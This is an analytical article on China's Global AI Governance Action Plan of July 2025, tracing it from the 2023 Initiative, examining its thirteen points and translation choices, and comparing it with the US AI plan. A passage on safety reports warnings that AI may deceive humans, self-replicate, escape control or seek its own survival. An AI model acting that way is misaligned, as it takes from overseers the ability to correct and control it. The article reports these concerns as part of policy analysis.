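# China's Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025

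## From the 2023 Initiative to the 2025 Action Plan

The Global AI Governance Action Plan is a 13-point document on international cooperation in artificial intelligence (AI). China released it in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, the opening day of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) and three days after the United States published its own AI plan. It covers subjects from data centres and open-source software to safety testing and help for developing countries, with the United Nations as the main channel for governing the technology.

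The Action Plan is not a treaty and binds nobody. No government signed it, and it has no clause that would allow one to. The official English text, *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), calls on governments, companies, research institutes and individual citizens to act. It encourages the leading AI countries to help the others and supports two new UN bodies. It sets no deadline, budget or duty to report.

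### The conference

Shanghai has held WAIC, a trade fair with a diplomatic meeting attached, every year since 2018. According to the Information Office of Shanghai Municipality's *Press Release for Media Briefing of the Shanghai Municipal Government* (2025), the organisers expected more than 800 companies in July 2025, with over 40 large AI models and over 60 robots on show. Ten bodies hosted the event. The list of hosts begins with the Foreign Ministry, ahead of the National Development and Reform Commission (China's economic planning agency), and ends with the city government.

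The diplomatic half is the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance, which began in 2024. Ministers and officials from over 30 other countries and international organisations attended the 2025 session, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter from a Beijing AI safety group.

The conference gained political standing in 2024, when Premier Li Qiang, China's second-ranked official, gave the opening speech. Concordia AI notes that nobody of his rank had attended before. He returned in 2025 and on the same morning proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). By July 2025, then, WAIC had become a place where the Chinese leadership announced AI policy to foreigners, and a document released there carried more weight than one might expect at a technology exhibition. Xi Jinping opened the 2026 conference, according to Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World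 Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026).

### The 2023 Initiative

The Action Plan builds on the Global AI Governance Initiative (the 2023 Initiative), a statement of principles that Xi put forward in October 2023. The 2023 Initiative consists of a preamble and eleven one-paragraph proposals. China later filed it with a UN commission in Chinese and English, along with the Action Plan and two texts from the years between. The whole file is available from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, as *Contribution by China to the CSTD 2025-2026 priority theme* (2025). The Chinese and English do not always match, so it is useful to have both.

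In the preamble, China asks countries to put equal emphasis on development and *anquan*, a word that means both safety and security. Translators mostly wrote "security" in 2023 but often wrote "safety" in the later texts, sometimes for the same Chinese phrase. A change from one English word to the other in these documents is therefore not evidence of a change in policy.

The Initiative's second proposal says that a country supplying AI products or services to another should respect that country's sovereignty and obey its laws. The Chinese version also demands that the supplier accept the other country's legal jurisdiction, but the English version does not. China also opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or interfere in another state's internal affairs, "social systems and social order". The Initiative defines none of these terms, so each government can decide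 what counts as interference.

China asks developers to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". This request is part of a proposal to test systems according to their level of risk and make them easier to explain, predict and trace. The proposal leaves open how a developer would show that a system is under control, and to whom.

The 2023 Initiative has one sentence on military AI, which says that all countries, "especially major countries", should take a prudent and responsible attitude to developing and using it. The Initiative proposes no ban or limit on any type of weapon. The sentence beside it is more concrete and calls for keeping AI from terrorists and organised criminals.

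The Initiative's sharpest language concerns technology barriers. It says every country, whatever its size, strength or social system, should have an equal right to develop and use AI. China opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to hold others back, and it opposes using technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures to disrupt the supply chain. The Initiative names no country, though American limits on chip exports to China are the obvious target. Here too the Chinese text is harsher than the English. It twice calls the obstruction malicious, and the English translation omits the word both times.

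China's request to the UN, by contrast, was cautious. China wanted developing countries to have more of a voice, and it supported *discussions* within the UN framework about setting up an international institution to govern AI. The remaining proposals cover privacy, discrimination, ethics review, decision-making by consensus and the use of AI tools to manage AI risks. Few governments would object to these proposals as stated, and they barely specify who would do what.

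### From July 2024 to July 2025

On 4 July 2024, Chen Jining, the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai, announced China's next text, the Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance, at the opening ceremony of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (Concordia AI, 2024). Much of the Declaration repeats the 2023 Initiative. Its additions include the effect of AI on jobs, public consultation on AI policy and public AI literacy. More important for what followed, it supports the UN as the "main channel" for AI governance, a phrase that returns in the Action Plan. This is a firmer position than the Initiative's support for discussions. The Declaration also drops the Initiative's references to military AI, exclusive groups and coercive measures, and replaces the last two with only a mild request to avoid technical barriers.

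The English text of the Declaration uses the phrases "we agree", "we resolve" and "we decide", as if several parties had negotiated it, but it lists no parties. In several places where these phrases appear, the Chinese verb is *yuan* (to be willing), which is translated as "is ready to" in China's next text. A reader with only the English could easily mistake a statement of willingness for an agreement among states.

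In the same month, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution sponsored by China, *Enhancing International Cooperation on Capacity-Building of Artificial Intelligence* (A/RES/78/311). Capacity building means helping a country acquire the infrastructure, skills, data and institutions to use and govern AI. In *China's Pivot on Global AI*, a 2026 essay for the Carnegie Endowment, Arindrajit Basu describes the resolution as connecting AI with sustainable development and national sovereignty. The Assembly adopted it by consensus, without a vote. Like nearly all Assembly resolutions, it is a recommendation, and its subject is much narrower than that of the 2023 Initiative. But China could now cite the support of the whole UN membership for at least one of its aims.

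In September 2024 China followed the resolution with a programme for carrying it out, the *AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All*, which it issued in its own name. Foreign Minister Wang Yi presented it at a meeting that China and Zambia convened during the General Assembly, according to the AI Ethics and Governance Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Capacity-Building Action Plan For Good and For All* (2024). The plan has five general goals, followed by ten paragraphs on what China would do, including building joint laboratories, sharing teaching material and helping to assemble datasets in more languages. The government also promised in one of these paragraphs to hold ten workshops and seminars, mainly for developing countries, by the end of 2025. The other three Chinese texts in the UNCTAD file contain no promises that an outsider could check by counting.

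Also in September 2024, the UN's member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation annexed to their Pact for the Future. China later presented the Action Plan as a way of carrying out the Compact.

In December 2024 China and Zambia launched the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building. At the UN, a group of friends is an informal group of states with a shared interest. Such a group cannot make decisions for the UN, but this one gave China a regular audience. Representatives of over 70 countries and international organisations attended its second meeting, in New York on 6 May 2025, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* (2025). Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, reported at the meeting that the two chairs had surveyed member states on what they expected of the group. Basu credits the group with tabling the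 resolution of July 2024, but by Concordia AI's dates the group started five months after the resolution passed.

By then the Foreign Ministry had begun the workshops, holding one in Shanghai in September 2024 and another at Tsinghua University in Beijing in May 2025. The Beijing workshop lasted most of a week and was attended by 37 people from 35 developing countries. Concordia AI saw the workshops as a sign that China wanted to lead on capacity building in developing countries, but found details of implementation "sparse".

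The last step came in July 2025, shortly before WAIC. The leaders of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, issued a statement on AI governance. According to *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, the leaders rejected fragmented and duplicate governance arrangements and reaffirmed that the UN should stay at the centre. China's preference for the UN now had explicit backing from several other large developing countries.

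On the day of the release, China's Foreign Ministry linked the Action Plan to these earlier steps. In *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, Ma (2025) named the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 resolution and the BRICS statement as a good basis for a common framework. He said the Action Plan would turn the consensus of the international community into concrete actions. Some consensus did exist, but the resolution and the BRICS statement mainly establish that poorer countries should get help with AI and that the UN should be at the centre, so reading them as endorsements of all thirteen points would go too far.

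### Who wrote it

No public account of the drafting is known. Chinese officials have not named the drafters, the body that employed them, or any governments, companies or experts consulted. The Information Office of Shanghai Municipality described the conference programme in some detail on 10 July 2025, sixteen days before the release, without mentioning an action plan.

The remaining evidence about who wrote the Action Plan is indirect. The Foreign Ministry's website lists the conference as the publisher. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Key global AI governance initiatives unveiled at WAIC 2025* (2025) lists the plan among five launches at the opening ceremony and names no author. According to a Chinese press report, Huanqiu's *共绘全球人工智能发展蓝图* (2025) (roughly, "Jointly drawing a blueprint for global AI development"), the planning commission's director released a collection of case studies,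 the weather service released a disaster-warning system, and the Foreign Ministry released the Action Plan. Basu, however, writes that Premier Li unveiled it. The government did not publish Li's full speech, so it is hard to know how much he said about the plan. The Foreign Ministry is the most likely lead author because it released the plan and was the first-named host of the conference, but it may have released a text that another body wrote.

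The wording is perhaps the best clue to how the Action Plan was drafted. Much of its sixth point, on data, comes straight from the two Chinese texts of 2024. In Chinese, the clause on exploring a global platform for sharing data is word for word from the capacity-building plan, and the clause on building high-quality datasets for AI development is word for word from the Shanghai Declaration. Foreign governments may have commented on a draft, but these sentences came from China's own earlier documents, not from a new negotiation.

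Chinese commentators have nonetheless described the Action Plan as a joint product. In the state newspaper China Daily, Liu Dian of Fudan University calls it "jointly initiated by China and global partners" (Liu 2025, *A new paradigm*). In a column for the state news agency Xinhua, Liang (2025, *Solidarity, inclusiveness and a future for all*) writes of China's "joint release" with its international partners. Neither names a partner. Ma came closest to an official version of this claim at the High-Level Meeting, when he thanked "all countries for their contributions to its adoption", but he named no countries and did not explain what adopting the plan had involved. According to Concordia AI, the meeting had no immediate outputs. With no list of partners, vote or signature to check, readers cannot verify the claim of joint authorship.

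Concordia AI considered the Action Plan's effect uncertain because it was released under WAIC's name rather than directly by the central government, and because nobody had publicly identified a government body to implement it. Chinese ministries do sometimes issue such documents under their own names. China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) reports that the planning commission and other departments jointly issued a plan for international AI cooperation at the next WAIC, a year later. Why they did not do so in 2025 is unclear. Using the conference's name may have made the text look less like a national position, and the Shanghai Declaration had set a precedent for doing so.

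China presented the Action Plan alone at the UN. Fu Cong sent it to the Secretary-General on 30 July 2025, four days after its release. In his letter (Fu, 2025, *Carta de fecha 30 de julio de 2025 dirigida al Secretario General*, Spanish version), he described the plan as further follow-up to the Global Digital Compact, asked the Secretary-General to circulate it as a General Assembly document, and mentioned no co-sponsors. The UN issued the letter and plan together as A/79/980, dated 31 July, under the agenda item on following up major UN conferences. Any member state can request circulation, which involves no Assembly debate or vote. The plan therefore became part of the UN's records but not a UN position. When China filed the text again in November 2025, with the UN's Commission on Science and Technology for Development, UNCTAD published it under the heading "Contribution by China", with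 a disclaimer that the views were the contributor's own.

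## What the thirteen points say

The Action Plan is about 1,500 words long in English: a two-paragraph preamble, then thirteen points of one paragraph each. In brief, the points are to:

1. Build digital infrastructure and spread the use of AI worldwide, in support of the UN's 2030 development goals.
2. Set up international research platforms, keep policy friendly to innovation and remove technology barriers.
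3. Use AI in factories, shops, farms, schools and hospitals, and for self-driving vehicles and smart cities.
4. Build clean power, networks, data centres and computing capacity, and help the Global South (the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and elsewhere) to use AI.
5. Support open-source communities and platforms across borders.
6. Produce better training data and let data flow freely within the law, while protecting privacy.
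7. Set standards for AI's use of energy and water, and apply AI to climate and biodiversity problems.
8. Agree on technical standards through existing international bodies.
9. Have governments lead the way by using reliable AI in public services.
10. Assess, test and manage the risks of AI.
11. Carry out the Global Digital Compact, with the UN as the main channel.
12. Help developing countries with capacity building.
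13. Keep companies, researchers and officials from different countries in contact.

Most of the plan is about building and using AI. Only point 10 is entirely about safety, though points 5, 8, 9, 12 and 13 touch on it.

The plan does not make clear who has to do any of these things. The phrase "we need to" occurs more than twenty times in the English text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs but has no equivalent in the Chinese text that Huanqiu published. The Chinese points consist mostly of verbs without a subject ("explore tiered management", "increase investment"), a common style in Chinese policy documents. An English translator has to supply a subject, and "we" is the obvious choice, but it makes the plan read more like a set of joint obligations than the original does. The plan has no signatories or implementing body that "we" could refer to, and it sets no deadlines, using only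 terms such as "timely", "regularly" and "early operation".

### Two effects of translation

The word *anquan*, which means both safety and security, appears seven times in the Chinese version of point 10. The official translator wrote "safety" for the governance of AI, "security" for data and "secure" for development standards. In point 8, where the word refers to a field that needs technical standards, the translation is "security". Each choice is reasonable, but an English reader could easily conclude that the drafters had separate programmes for safety and security.

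In one clause of point 10, the translator wrote "safety" where the Chinese has no *anquan*. The English calls for sharing information on "AI safety risks and threats", while a literal translation would be "advance the building of mechanisms for threat information sharing and emergency handling". "Threat information" is a familiar cybersecurity term for information such as details of attacks and software flaws. The Chinese wording could also cover one laboratory warning another about dangerous behaviour in a model, but that reading seems much more natural in the English.

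Other translators have handled *anquan* differently. The English version of CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), a set of voluntary safety promises that Chinese companies published at the same conference, mostly translates it as "security and safety". An English translation of a draft Chinese standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, uses "safety" for *anquan* in the title but places the document under "Cybersecurity Technology", where "security" is also *anquan*.

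The other translation problem is in the preamble, where the English calls AI "an international public good that benefits humanity". The Chinese says 也可以是, meaning AI "can also be" such a good. If AI already is one, a country that withholds chips or models is keeping others from something they have a claim to, but under the Chinese wording governments would first have to make AI a public good. The Chinese claim is also easier to defend, since companies can and do charge for AI or refuse to supply it.

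The phrase comes from a speech that Xi Jinping gave in April 2025 to the Politburo, the Communist Party's top 24 officials. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* (2025), the official summary of the session was the first time the Chinese government described AI this way. Two separate English versions of the summary, CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2025) and a Georgetown University translation of Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), both use "can be". In Chinese, the plan's next sentence, on unprecedented opportunities and risks, also matches the summary word for word. The drafters therefore kept Xi's "can be", and the stronger claim appears only in the plan's English version. It is not known whether the translator intended the difference.

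### Safety

In Point 10, the Action Plan calls for timely risk assessment and "targeted prevention and response measures", which should lead to a widely recognised framework for governing AI safety. It also proposes to "explore" tiered and categorised management, which means sorting AI systems by type and level of risk. A tool for hospital diagnosis, for example, would face stricter rules than a spelling checker. The plan does not set out any tiers or criteria for assigning systems to them.

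The plan next lists a system for testing and evaluating risk, the sharing of threat information, and emergency response. It does not define an emergency, provide for a contact in each government or set any rule about what to report, all of which an emergency mechanism between countries would need at a minimum. At the April session, Xi had called for technology monitoring, early warning and emergency response, but only emergency response is in the plan.

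The technical part of point 10 is one sentence about investing more in research and development, following secure development standards, and making AI more interpretable (easier for people to understand how it reaches its outputs), transparent and safe. Concordia AI summarises this sentence as more research spending on interpretability, transparency and safety. That reading is plausible but slightly stronger than the text, which does not specify what the research spending is for. Concordia AI also describes a "global framework" for sharing threat information, although the word "global" is not in that clause.

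Point 10 also includes traceability for AI services, to prevent misuse. A traceability rule might require a provider to label AI-generated images, keep logs of what users did, or record which version of a model produced an answer. These measures affect privacy very differently, and the plan does not distinguish between them.

Three other points bear on safety. Point 8 proposes developing standards through the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, with industry helping to speed up the work. Point 9 calls for regular safety assessment of the AI systems that governments use in public services. This is perhaps the plan's clearest safety request, because it covers a definite set of systems and an identifiable group of people could carry it out. Point 12 proposes "mutual recognition platforms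 for safety assessment".

None of the thirteen points mentions red lines (limits that no AI system or developer may cross), loss of human control over AI, or the use of AI to make weapons. The nearest wording is the general reference to "misuse and abuse". All three subjects came up in Shanghai that week:

- Chinese and foreign scientists met there from 22 to 25 July and signed the Shanghai Consensus, which warns that future systems may deceive humans and escape their control. The signatories, who included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, called for global red lines on the behaviour of AI systems, in a form that others could verify.
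- Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI released the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, a guide for developers of general-purpose models. It has red lines and early warning indicators for cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, self-replication, deception and several other dangers. A companion report applied them to 18 models.
- Yu Xiaohui, the head of a government-affiliated research academy, warned at the conference that people could misuse advanced AI in connection with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Zheng Nanning, the professor who had briefed the Politburo in April, warned that AI in charge of its own training could exceed human control.

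Hinton's keynote on 26 July, the day the plan was released, was also about AI takeover. He argued that AI agents will want to survive so that they can achieve the goals people give them (Jin and Qian, 2025, *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*).

Most of this comes from Concordia AI, which has a stake in the subject because it co-wrote the Framework and its chief executive signed the Consensus. But the documents and speeches are public, and they make it very unlikely that the drafters were unaware of these risks. The drafters may have thought a text meant for all UN members was the wrong place to raise them, though no official has given a reason for leaving them out.

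The companies' commitments, which have 22 signatories by Concordia AI's count, fall somewhere in between. The signatories promise to appoint someone responsible for safety, to have experts attack their models before release to find weaknesses, and to assess the risk of abuse in "high-risk scenarios". CnAISDA, a network of Chinese institutions that presents itself as the counterpart of foreign AI safety institutes, does not define these scenarios, and the commitments do not mention loss of control. But they tie each promise to a company, which the Action Plan never does.

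### An illustration: accepting another country's test

The proposal for mutual recognition is among the most specific in the plan. It would apply, for example, if a laboratory in country A had tested and passed a medical chatbot made by a company there, and the health ministry in country B wanted to buy the chatbot without repeating the test.

The ministry would need to know what the test covered. Suppose country A used China's rules for generative AI, which took effect in November 2025. According to China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), these rules cover 31 main risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top of the list. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month. Some of the 31 risks match international practice, but a pass could mean mainly that the chatbot avoids politically sensitive answers. The ministry might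 not learn how often the chatbot recommends a dangerous dose.

Both countries would also have to accept the same method and the same pass mark. The test would have to include the languages that patients in country B speak (the Chinese rules require questions in every language a service supports). Somebody would have to check that the laboratory was competent and independent of the company. The ministry would need to see evidence, but the company would want to protect its secrets. Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* lists much of this as work for scientists in China, the United States and elsewhere: which capabilities to test, what evidence to require before deployment, and how to run independent checks without exposing a model's parameters or trade secrets.

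If the company updated the model a month after the test, the result might no longer hold, so the two countries would also need a rule for retesting. Country B's law would have to let the ministry rely on a foreign certificate, and it would have to specify who is responsible if a patient is harmed.

The plan supplies very little of this. It includes the idea of a platform, a general call for a testing system, and the names of three organisations where governments and companies could negotiate standards. It does not specify the scope of the tests, the pass mark, the approval of laboratories, access to evidence, retesting or liability. Existing practice would not fill the gap for the most advanced models. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) describes industry testing of these models as voluntary and without standardised coordination. It adds that developers often look for dangerous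 capabilities, such as helping with a cyberattack, and that this is different from verifying that a system is safe or reliable.

The Chinese term in point 12, *huren* (互认), means mutual recognition. A platform where countries publish their test reports and each decides how to interpret them would be much easier to build, but it would only be an exchange of information.

### Open source

Point 5 calls for cross-border open-source communities, "secure, reliable" platforms to host their work, and better compatibility between products. Anyone may read, change and reuse the code of open-source software. In AI, the term often also covers open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

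The Action Plan calls for sharing "basic resources", which it does not define, and development resources "such as technical documentation and API documentation". API documentation explains how to connect other software to a product. The plan does not mention model parameters, and a company could publish both kinds of document for a model that it keeps entirely closed.

Point 5 also provides for an "open-source compliance system" and for safety guidelines. In ordinary software, compliance usually means checking that people follow licence terms, but the plan does not specify whether it means that or something broader. The English wording, "the technical safety guidelines for open-source communities", sounds like a reference to an existing document, but Chinese has no definite article, and the plan identifies no such guidelines. Because a developer cannot recall an open-weight model once people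 have downloaded it, guidelines that apply only after release would come too late for the most serious misuse.

The last sentence of point 5 limits the whole idea to "non-sensitive technology resources". The plan doesn't define "sensitive", so each government can decide what counts. The United States could treat advanced chip designs as sensitive, and China could do the same with its strongest models, without contradicting the text. Writing in DigiChina's *Forum* after the July 2026 conference, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies noted media reports that China might restrict access to its open-source models.

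Point 6 similarly says that the flow of data should be "lawful, orderly and free". The 2024 capacity-building plan had the same phrase but included the word "cross-border", which the Action Plan omits in both languages.

### What leading countries should provide

Point 4 calls for helping the Global South in "truly accessing and utilizing AI". Most of that phrase comes from the 2024 capacity-building plan, which mentioned only access, so the reference to using AI is new. Point 4 also includes a unified system of standards for computing power but doesn't explain what the standards would measure.

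Point 12 has the actual list of assistance. It encourages "leading countries in AI" to do six things for developing countries:

- cooperate on AI infrastructure
- set up joint laboratories
- build the mutual recognition platforms
- run education and training programmes
- hold events that match suppliers of AI with buyers
- develop high-quality datasets and language collections together

The list does not include money, chips or free access to models. The matching events are ordinary trade promotion, which may well help buyers but also helps the country selling the products. The plan does not define "leading countries" either. The term presumably covers both China and the United States, but the plan commits neither of them to anything. The 2024 document used the phrase "China is ready to", whereas in the Action Plan China encourages a group of countries that includes itself.

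Point 12 ends with public AI literacy and the "digital and intelligent rights and interests" of women and children, another phrase from the 2024 plan.

### The United Nations

Point 11 makes the UN "the main channel" for AI governance. This leaves room for other channels, and the plan does not say what should happen if two channels conflict. The plan also does not mention WAICO, which Premier Li wanted to base in Shanghai.

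The plan supports two bodies that did not yet exist in July 2025. One is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Scientific Panel), a group of experts who assess the evidence on AI. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the UN Global Dialogue), a forum where all member states discuss the subject. The Chinese text leaves "independent" out of the panel's name, but this probably means little, since naming the panel was up to the UN. Under the plan, the two bodies would "facilitate meaningful discussions" but would not write rules or inspect anyone.

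Point 11 also calls for a "multilateral" system of digital governance, which normally means one run by states. The English title of point 13 uses "multi-stakeholder", which in debates about internet governance usually means that companies, engineers and civil society share in decisions with governments. The Chinese title uses a looser phrase, 多方参与 ("with many parties taking part"), although the 2023 Initiative used the standard Chinese term for stakeholders. The body of point 13 fits the looser phrase. Companies would hold dialogues and learn from each other, and think tanks would create platforms for exchange, but neither would have a vote.

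### Compared with the 2023 Initiative

The main differences, taken from the bilingual file that China (2025) sent to the UN, are these:

| Subject | 2023 Initiative | 2025 Action Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | AI "always remains under human control" | "Safety and controllability" as a principle |
| Military AI | Prudence, especially from major countries | Nothing |
| Terrorists and organised crime | Joint action against their use of AI | "Misuse and abuse", by no one in particular |
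| Disinformation and interference | Explicit opposition | Respect for sovereignty |
| Technology barriers | Opposition to exclusive groups, monopolies and coercive measures | "Reduce and remove technology barriers" |
| Open source | AI technologies under open-source terms | Open flow of "non-sensitive" resources |
| The UN | Discussions about an institution to govern AI | "Main channel", with a scientific panel and a dialogue |
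| AI's own energy and water use | Nothing | Efficiency standards |

The plan keeps the core of the 2023 safety proposals. Both texts cover testing, tiered management, traceability, privacy, bias and help for developing countries. Both also include interpretability, though the English version of the 2023 text translates the same Chinese term as "explainability". The plan drops predictability, which the 2023 text listed next to explainability, as well as ethics review, accountability, consensus-based decisions and the demand for "equal rights, equal opportunities, and equal rules". The additions are mostly practical, such as computing infrastructure, public-sector use, named standards bodies, threat information and emergency response.

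Some of these omissions date from the Shanghai Declaration of 2024. But the Declaration's passages on terrorists, the manipulation of public opinion, obeying the laws of the receiving country and "human decision-making and supervision" disappeared only in 2025. The wording on trade, however, became a little firmer. The Declaration asked countries to "avoid" technical barriers, while the Plan's "reduce and remove" implies that the barriers already exist.

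The omissions make the Action Plan easier for other governments to support, but they are weak evidence that China changed its position. China submitted the Initiative to the UN alongside the plan and did not withdraw any of it. According to Concordia AI, Premier Li argued in his speech on the day of the release that humans should always control AI. A year later, Xi spoke about "loss of control" at the same conference. Arcesati writes in DigiChina that this was Xi's first known mention of that risk specifically for AI.

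## How Chinese officials and outside experts read the plan

### The official reading

Premier Li Qiang set out China's position when he opened the World Artificial Intelligence Conference on 26 July. *Global Solidarity in the AI Era* (2025), an account from WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, lists his three suggestions as wider access to AI, more cooperation on innovation and stronger joint governance.

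Li warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. Sobhan (2025) led with that phrase in *China calls for global 'consensus' on AI regulation*, for the German broadcaster DW. Li also wanted all countries and companies to have equal rights to use AI, according to The China-Global South Project's *China Plans Global AI Coordination Body* (2025). *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (Cao, 2025) reports that he called current AI governance fragmented and asked for rules with broad support. The risks he named were hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), deepfakes and "AI proliferation".

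Li also said China was willing to share its "AI development experience and technological products", especially with the Global South, according to a Xinhua report on LINE Today. The Action Plan contains no such offer, but foreign readers often credit it with what Li said on stage. Mok (2025), in *The US Aims to Win the AI Race*, writes that China "pledges to share its technologies" in the plan. Biegon (2025), in *Toward a Shared Future*, a report for Kenya's state broadcaster, lists the creation of WAICO as one of the plan's key features, though that also came from Li.

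Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, described the plan three days later in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on July 29, 2025* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025). He said its "13 feasible actions" draw on other countries' experience and promote "safe and controllable AI". He singled out sovereignty, fairness, energy and the environment, but not safety testing or emergency response. He made a fairly modest claim for the plan, presenting it as China's contribution to better governance.

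Chinese academics claimed more for the plan. Liang, of Tsinghua University, argues that international agreement on AI is fragile, weakly binding and unevenly carried out, and that the plan turns "shared values into shared actions". His criticism of international agreement is fair, but it applies equally to the plan. As evidence of the plan's spirit of solidarity, Liang counts 20 uses of "global" and 16 of "international". Several uses of "global" are in names, such as the Global South and the Global Digital Compact, and a word count doesn't show whether anyone will act. He also calls each of the thirteen actions a globally coordinated effort, although point 9 is mostly about what governments should do in their own public services.

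Liu sees the plan as moving AI governance from a technology-centred to a development-centred approach. He bases this on "aligning with development goals", which he treats as the central principle, although the plan lists it third among six unranked principles. The balance of the plan's thirteen points is better evidence for his reading. He is less convincing when he contrasts the plan's tiered risk management with "one-size-fits-all regulations", because China had already proposed tiers in 2023 and the EU's rules also vary with risk.

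Jun Wu, a colleague of Liu's at Fudan University, shares some of this enthusiasm. In *From innovation to deployment*, Wu (2025) reads the plan as a bet on deploying AI at large scale more than on research breakthroughs, and thinks this could help poorer countries catch up. But Wu calls the promises of inclusion "state-centric" and, like Western critics, finds them short of "operational substance". The environmental pledges, for example, are largely aspirational without transparent carbon accounting or independent checks.

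### The contrast with America's plan

The Trump administration published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. The introduction on the plan's White House page describes "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The 28-page plan has three parts, covering faster innovation, more infrastructure at home, and diplomacy and security. Trump issued three executive orders with it to put some of the proposals into effect.

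AGORA's full text of the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) has a short passage on international bodies, including the UN, the G7, the G20 and the ITU. The administration complains that too many of their efforts have favoured burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct, or have been influenced by Chinese companies trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It says American officials should use their position in these bodies to promote innovation and "counter authoritarian influence".

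That is a plan to compete inside the institutions, and the administration had taken at least one step toward this. Mok notes that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had endorsed the ITU's American head for a second term, a year before the usual schedule. But Kenton Thibaut, one of six experts in the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of the dueling US and Chinese AI action plans*, doubts that the United States still has the diplomats for the job, because the State Department was cutting staff who knew these organisations well.

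The two plans compare as follows:

| Subject | US plan | Action Plan |
|---|---|---|
| International bodies | Use American influence in them against China's | The UN as "main channel" |
| Other countries | Sell complete American AI systems to members of an "AI alliance" | Training, joint laboratories and trade events for developing countries |
| Trade limits | Tighter export controls, with tariffs as a threat to partners who undercut them | "Reduce and remove technology barriers" |
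| Interpretability | A research programme under DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency | More investment, with no amount or agency |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Government tests of the most advanced models, and screening of synthetic DNA orders | Nothing |
| Emergencies | AI added to American agencies' incident response plans | Threat information and emergency response, with no agency named |
| Energy | Faster permits and a larger grid | Efficiency standards for energy and water |

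The American plan consists mainly of instructions to federal agencies, while the Chinese plan is an appeal to foreigners. Many commentators nevertheless took their difference in tone as a difference in national character. Liang found the American plan's geopolitical undertones "unmistakable" beside China's talk of sharing. Mok calls the Chinese plan a charm offensive and points out that China keeps its strategy for winning the competition in other documents. Comparing the American plan with one of those would probably be much less flattering to China.

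Some readers also thought China and the United States were swapping roles on safety, with China now the more careful one. Just Security's *Dueling Strategies for Global AI Leadership?* contrasts American deregulation with China's call for a "widely recognized safety governance framework". There is some support for this reading, since the Trump administration had revoked President Biden's order on AI and its plan would steer federal money away from states with "burdensome" AI rules.

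The American text, however, is more specific about dangerous capabilities. It includes testing the most advanced models for their use in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and assigns this work to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Another proposal would require institutions with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers. China's Action Plan has no counterpart to either measure. The Americans treat these risks as a matter of national security, to be handled mostly at home and with allies, whereas China presents safety as a subject for all countries but leaves out the gravest risks.

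The timing has attracted more speculation than it deserves. Graham Brookie of the Atlantic Council writes that the three-day gap "is no coincidence", without giving evidence. Mok allows that it may be one. The known dates favour Mok:

- Shanghai had described the conference programme on 10 July, almost two weeks before the American release.
- By 24 July China had invited representatives of over 40 countries and international organisations, according to *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on July 24, 2025* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025).
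- Trump had ordered the American plan in the early days of his second term, which began that January.

Three days is also very little time to write such a text, clear it with ministries and translate it, and many of its phrases came from Chinese documents of 2024. Even the title had a Chinese precedent in the capacity-building "action plan" of September 2024. Officials may still have made late changes, and they certainly used the contrast with Trump's plan. When a reporter asked about that plan on 24 July, Guo answered that the emphasis should not be on "confrontation and competition".

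In *China issues action plan for global AI governance*, an article for the Communist Party newspaper Global Times, Zhang and Chen (2025) then objected to a CNBC report that described a competition and quoted an expert saying "two camps" were forming. Their rebuttal relies on an unnamed Chinese expert, who seems to concede most of CNBC's point by calling the rivalry "a contest of visions" over whose path appeals to the rest of the world.

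Mark Scott of the Atlantic Council suggests that China and the United States could cooperate on shared datasets in fields such as public health, because both governments want better data. The American plan makes this look unlikely. In it, the administration calls data "a national strategic asset", warns that adversaries have "raced ahead" in collecting it, and says it wants the United States to build the largest scientific datasets in the world. Just Security concludes that neither country's plan has a credible mechanism for bridging differences. The Action Plan does support the UN Global Dialogue, where both countries could talk, but discussion there can't settle a dispute over chips.

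### Safety without an owner

Concordia AI gave the most sympathetic foreign-language reading of the plan's safety content. It called the proposals detailed and saw strong support for international measures such as joint testing and emergency protocols. It also noted that the points on open source and capacity building now mention safety, when one might have expected them to cover only development. It had reservations about who would carry out the proposals.

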